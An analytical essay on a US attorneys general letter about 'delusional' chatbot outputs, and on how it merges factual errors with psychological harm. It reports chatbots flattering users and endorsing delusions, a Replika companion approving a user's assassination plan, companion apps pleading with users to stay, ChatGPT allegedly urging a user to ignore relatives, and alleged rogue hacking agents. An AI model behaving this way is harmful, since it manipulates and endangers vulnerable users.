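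The attorneys general also call these outputs "dark patterns", a term for designs that impair people's ability to choose freely. A companion app that pleads with users to stay could fit that description, but a wrong date hardly could, because nobody designed it to influence the user.

### What the 16 demands would change

The letter ends with 16 demands that the companies had to commit to by 16 January 2026. The attorneys general don't say which harm each demand should reduce. The table groups all 16 by their likely effects.

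| Demand | Likely effect on factual error | Likely effect on psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| Train the people who rate replies to recognise sycophantic and delusional outputs | Fewer errors that come from agreeing with the user | Less flattery and fewer endorsed delusions |
| Show a permanent warning where users type | Some users may check answers | Little effect on attachment |
| Report data sources and the subjects where a model may be unreliable | Users could avoid its weak subjects | Little |
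| Adopt policies against dark patterns, and keep revenue goals out of safety decisions | Little | Less pressure to keep users talking |
| Block harmful replies to children, adapt replies to age, and decide when to alert parents, professionals or police | Little | Direct protection, mainly for children |
| Test models before release, publish the results and admit outside auditors | Depends on whether the tests cover facts | Depends on whether they cover long conversations and vulnerable users |
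| Recall a product whose dangerous outputs the company can't stop | Hard to apply, since every model makes errors | Workable after a bad update |
| Log incidents publicly and notify users exposed to harmful outputs | A notice could correct a wrong dose | A notice may come after the belief has taken hold |
| Make named executives responsible, and open channels for complaints and whistleblowers | Depends on what the company counts | Depends on what the company counts |

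Of the letter's demands, only the warning and the report on unreliable subjects are useful mainly against factual errors. None requires a chatbot to abstain when it is unsure, cite its sources or search the web before answering. Companies must publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy, but not on complaints about false statements. A company could therefore meet most of the demands without making its chatbot more accurate, although the definition covers every false statement.

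The wide definition could also make a sensible demand unworkable. The attorneys general want companies to notify users promptly if they were exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. If every major error counted as potentially harmful, someone who received 20 replies a day would be due more than one notice a day on average, based on the 5.8% rate of major errors OpenAI found in late 2025, and would probably stop reading the notices. If a user already believes that someone is watching them, a notice about their conversations could even strengthen that belief.

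### One letter, several readings

Two of the companies responded to the letter by addressing different harms. OpenAI's statement, which Friedman (2025) gives in full in *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*, was about training ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to support. It did not mention accuracy. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, replied that it led the industry in making AI more accurate. These short press statements don't show everything the companies did, but they do show that a company could answer the letter by addressing only one of the harms.

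Reports of the letter varied in the same way. Rozen's *Big Tech warned over AI 'delusional' outputs by US attorneys general* (2025), for Reuters, described a warning that chatbots had encouraged users' delusions and created mental health risks. iPhone in Canada's *US Attorneys General Warn Google, Apple Over Risky AI Outputs* (2025), which credits Reuters, described concern about "inaccurate or 'delusional' outputs". The headline of Analytics Insight's *OpenAI, Google Under Fire, US Attorneys General Demand Urgent Fix* called the chatbots "hallucinating", the usual word for factual errors.

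Even one of the letter's leaders mixed the two harms when describing it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) presents the demands as a call for more quality control, and cites mental health struggles, self-harm and violence as the reason. The law firm Fox Rothschild then advised businesses that use chatbots to assess key risks "including delusion and bias". A business following this advice could not tell whether to check its chatbot's facts or its effect on distressed customers.

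### An incident entry with two subjects

The OECD's incident monitor also mixes the harms, partly because software writes its entries. The title and summary of one entry, *AI Chatbots Facilitate Violence and Harm, Raise Mental Health and Safety Concerns*, describe chatbots helping to plan violent attacks and giving harmful advice to users, including mental health patients. The explanation of why the case counts as an incident instead describes a study in which chatbots gave incorrect diagnoses and inappropriate health recommendations. The entry's harm tags are physical injury and psychological harm.

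That explanation does not account for the psychological tag. The tag may come from another article in the same entry, since the monitor groups related news reports. The summary and the explanation are both labeled as AI-generated, and the OECD warns that its entries do not represent its official views.

A separate OECD entry, *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions*, covers the analysis of 19 people's chat logs and is tagged with physical death and psychological harm. A count of entries tagged "psychological" would include both entries, although one explanation concerns wrong medical advice and the other concerns delusions and self-harm. The tags can't separate them because the OECD's list of harms has no type for false information. The count also wouldn't show the number of victims, since this entry alone describes 19 people.

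### What surveys ask

Pollsters merge the two harms less often because they can ask about one at a time. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* covers only false answers. The one in nine are people who look up facts with AI every day and say they have never noticed it hallucinating. This figure depends on users' ability to spot errors, so it can't be turned into an error rate. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* covers psychological harm. In April 2026, 43% of American adults were very concerned about it, up from 35% in June 2025.

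People's views of chatbots can differ sharply between loneliness and health information. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which 39% said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the opposite. Yet *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all those who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. The contrast is only suggestive, because health users were judging their own experience, while everyone surveyed was asked about other people's use of chatbots for loneliness. People may also find information helpful when it is wrong.

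The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a British survey, covers eight uses of AI, not just chatbots. ITI's *What does the public really think about AI?* (2025), an article for translators, reports that two-thirds of the survey's respondents had experienced AI harms "such as false information, financial fraud and deepfakes". This figure is hard to interpret because someone who once read a false answer counts the same as someone who lost their savings to a fraudster, and readers can't tell from it how many people experienced either.

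### Why people merge them

The best-documented explanation is that the same companies and products are behind both harms. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over both harms and, in the same suit, accused it of creating rogue AI agents that hacked into other companies. Hacking by software agents has little in common with a wrong diagnosis or a lonely teenager's attachment except the company responsible.

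People also use the same product for both kinds of need. In YouGov's April surveys, 30% of Americans said they had used AI for health advice, 25% for advice on a personal matter and 14% for companionship. The published results don't show how many had done all of these, so we can't tell from them how many people face both risks.

Broad legal categories are another well-documented reason. The December letter cites duties to warn users, avoid selling defective products, refrain from deceptive practices and protect children's privacy. If a company advertises its chatbot as safe, a state can cite either a bad diagnosis or a suicide as evidence against that claim. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a single sentence in which Iowa's attorney general contrasts OpenAI's claims of safety with medical advice, violence, suicide and the chatbot's pose as a "fake friend".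 EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes a similar deception suit that also cites addiction and the loss of critical thinking.

But the law does not require a definition of "delusional output" as broad as the one in the letter. In comments on the Federal Trade Commission's powers, the International Center for Law & Economics argues that liability for deception ordinarily depends on a material representation, omission or promise likely to mislead reasonable consumers. A wrong birthday in a reply is not automatically a deceptive claim by the company. The comments concern federal law, and state laws vary, but the distinction between a company's promises and its chatbot's mistakes matters under both. The legal explanation therefore accounts for the lawsuits better than it accounts for the letter's definition.

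The attorneys general come closest to citing sycophancy as the reason the two harms are treated as one. They say that training on human ratings encourages replies that match users' beliefs at the expense of the truth, and replies that fuel anger or reinforce negative emotions. Sycophancy contributes to both harms, as in Allan Brooks's case, but it can't explain why a chatbot guesses a stranger's birthday, since a wrong date doesn't flatter anyone. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, list sycophancy and hallucination as separate chatbot characteristics that may contribute to delusional thinking, together with the user's vulnerabilities and pattern of use. They call this mechanism provisional.

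Using psychiatric terms for factual errors makes the two harms sound alike. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, a study of questions about bowel disease, ChatGPT mistook the names of common drugs for the scientific names of mosquitoes and did not acknowledge the mistake. The researchers called these errors "AI hallucinations" and then "AI delusions", although no one in the study had delusions. Osler (2025) explains in *Hallucinating with AI* that, in clinical use, a hallucination is a false perception and a delusion is a false belief that persists despite clear evidence against it. A program that misidentifies a drug has not perceived anything. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes the resemblance between chatbot errors and psychiatric symptoms as superficial.

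Some psychiatrists wanted to change the vocabulary long before the letter. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”*, proposed "AI misinformation", partly because "hallucination" can stigmatise people who have real hallucinations. Other critics prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for the truth. Either term would make it harder to confuse a chatbot's error with a user's illness.

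The loose use of these words is documented, but their effect on readers is an inference. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same article, with "false" in one version and "delusional" in the other, and asking each group what kind of harm they expected.

Alarming words can also be useful to campaigners. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* warns that the term "AI psychosis" may be applied to people who have merely believed a chatbot's error and are otherwise in touch with reality. It also acknowledges that the term draws attention to companies' responsibility and presses them to act. That gives critics a reason to keep an imprecise term, but nothing in the December letter shows that the attorneys general chose their wording for this purpose.

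Vivid cases such as the bromide poisoning, which caused a man to hallucinate, probably also lead people to treat the two harms as one. *Bromine and Bromism* (2025), in Psychiatric Times, criticises a New York Post headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" for sensationalising a less dramatic case report. Some coverage was more careful, such as *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, which mentioned that the doctors did not have the chat logs.

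It is less certain that such cases spread more widely than statistics. The press also reported the broadcasters' figures on AI answers about the news and OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent. A fair test would compare how widely the press reported cases and statistics published at about the same time. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed only stories of psychiatric harm, so it can't supply that comparison.

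Data are lacking, but *Rethinking AI Psychosis* overstates the problem when it describes the evidence as only anecdotes, case reports and commentaries. Studies of hospital records now exist, but nobody has a reliable rate of injury from either harm. Without rates, officials can only list cases, and a single poisoning takes up as much space in a list as every hospital stay for psychosis. Missing data can't fully explain why the two harms are treated as one, though, because the attorneys general could have listed them separately.

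### The case for treating them together

A company owes its users reasonable care whatever kind of injury its product might cause. If separate regulators handled wrong answers and emotional harm, each might assume that a difficult case belonged to the other. The case of the man with bromide poisoning would have belonged to both, since his injury was physical and psychiatric.

Acting on both harms at once can also be faster. The attorneys general gave companies less than six weeks to commit to changes, while new laws for each harm could take years. Coordinated action by states sometimes works, though it can also take years. Meta, which the states sued in 2023, agreed in August 2026 to stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, according to Fortune. That timeline makes the settlement weak evidence that coordinated action is fast. The settlement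 also doesn't show that combining different harms helps, because the trial concerned teenagers' addiction to social media.

Osler also makes a philosophical argument that the two harms can be parts of one process. She starts from a thought experiment about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps addresses in a notebook. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he relies on it as other people rely on memory. On this view, if the notebook contained the wrong address for a museum, the mistake would be in Otto's own remembering. Osler argues that a chatbot can play the same role for someone who uses it to remember, plan or make sense of their life, so its errors become part of the user's thinking.

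Unlike a notebook, a chatbot can also agree with its user. Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told his Replika companion that he was a trained assassin, and it had replied with approval. Osler says that people in both situations hallucinate "with" AI, whereas the usual account is that AI hallucinates "at" them.

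Osler's account explains well how a false statement can become part of a delusion, but it is much less useful for classifying cases. Osler treats reliance on a tool as a matter of degree and uses "delusion" in a deliberately loose sense that could include a misremembered holiday as well as Chail's clinically diagnosed illness. The argument also doesn't cover someone who follows a chatbot's wrong dosage advice once and never uses the chatbot again.

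### The case against

Treating the two harms as one is a problem mainly because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other or make it worse. For example, instructing Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first made it much less sycophantic but much worse at responding to users' feelings and choices, so a regulator who looked only at sycophancy would have approved the change.

A combined count can hide this kind of trade-off. Suppose a company tests a sample of replies and finds 10 that endorse a user's delusion and 1,000 with other false statements. Under the letter's definition, that makes 1,010 delusional outputs. The next model endorses 20 delusions but makes only 500 other false statements. The total falls to 520, and the company can truthfully announce an improvement even though its chatbot now endorses twice as many delusions. A company could also stop its chatbot from endorsing delusions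 and get almost no credit, because the total would barely change.

These costs come mostly from the shared definition and count, while the benefits come mostly from having one authority that can act on both harms. The attorneys general could keep the benefits by sending one letter that defined false statements and psychologically risky behaviour separately and asked for test results on each.

### What an accuracy warning does for two people

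The demand for a permanent warning shows why the distinction matters in practice. Suppose every chatbot displays this warning above the typing box: "Answers may be wrong. Check anything important." The two users and all the figures below are invented.

In the earlier example of expected harm, half of users acted on a wrong dose of medicine, and the expected harm was £50 per question. If the warning persuades a fifth of those users to check the packet instead, the share who act falls from 50% to 40% and the expected harm falls to £40, even though the chatbot is just as inaccurate as before.

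That benefit depends on people noticing the warning and acting on it, and the letter cites no evidence that they do. In a lawsuit described in EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, the claimant alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a doctor but in later conversations dropped this advice, suggested specific drugs and played down symptoms of what became a near-fatal blood clot in the lungs. A permanent warning would have stayed on the screen throughout those conversations. But he also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to ignore friends and relatives who urged him to get help. If he trusted ChatGPT over them, he might well have ignored a written warning too.

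The other user is a widow who talks to a companion app every evening. It remembers her husband's name, asks about her day and never gets a fact wrong. She knows it is software. Over a year she has stopped seeing her friends, and she panics when the app is offline. The warning doesn't help her, because the app makes no errors for her to catch. For the same reason, the formula for expected harm gives zero, however dependent she becomes.

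The company might instead help the widow by stopping the companion from asking her to stay, or by telling her well before it alters the companion's personality, since users have reported grief after such changes. Neither step would make the doses a chatbot gives more accurate. The company would also need different evidence to find out whether each measure had worked. It could test the warning by counting how many people checked the packet before taking the medicine, but it would have to ask the widow some months later whether she was seeing her friends again.
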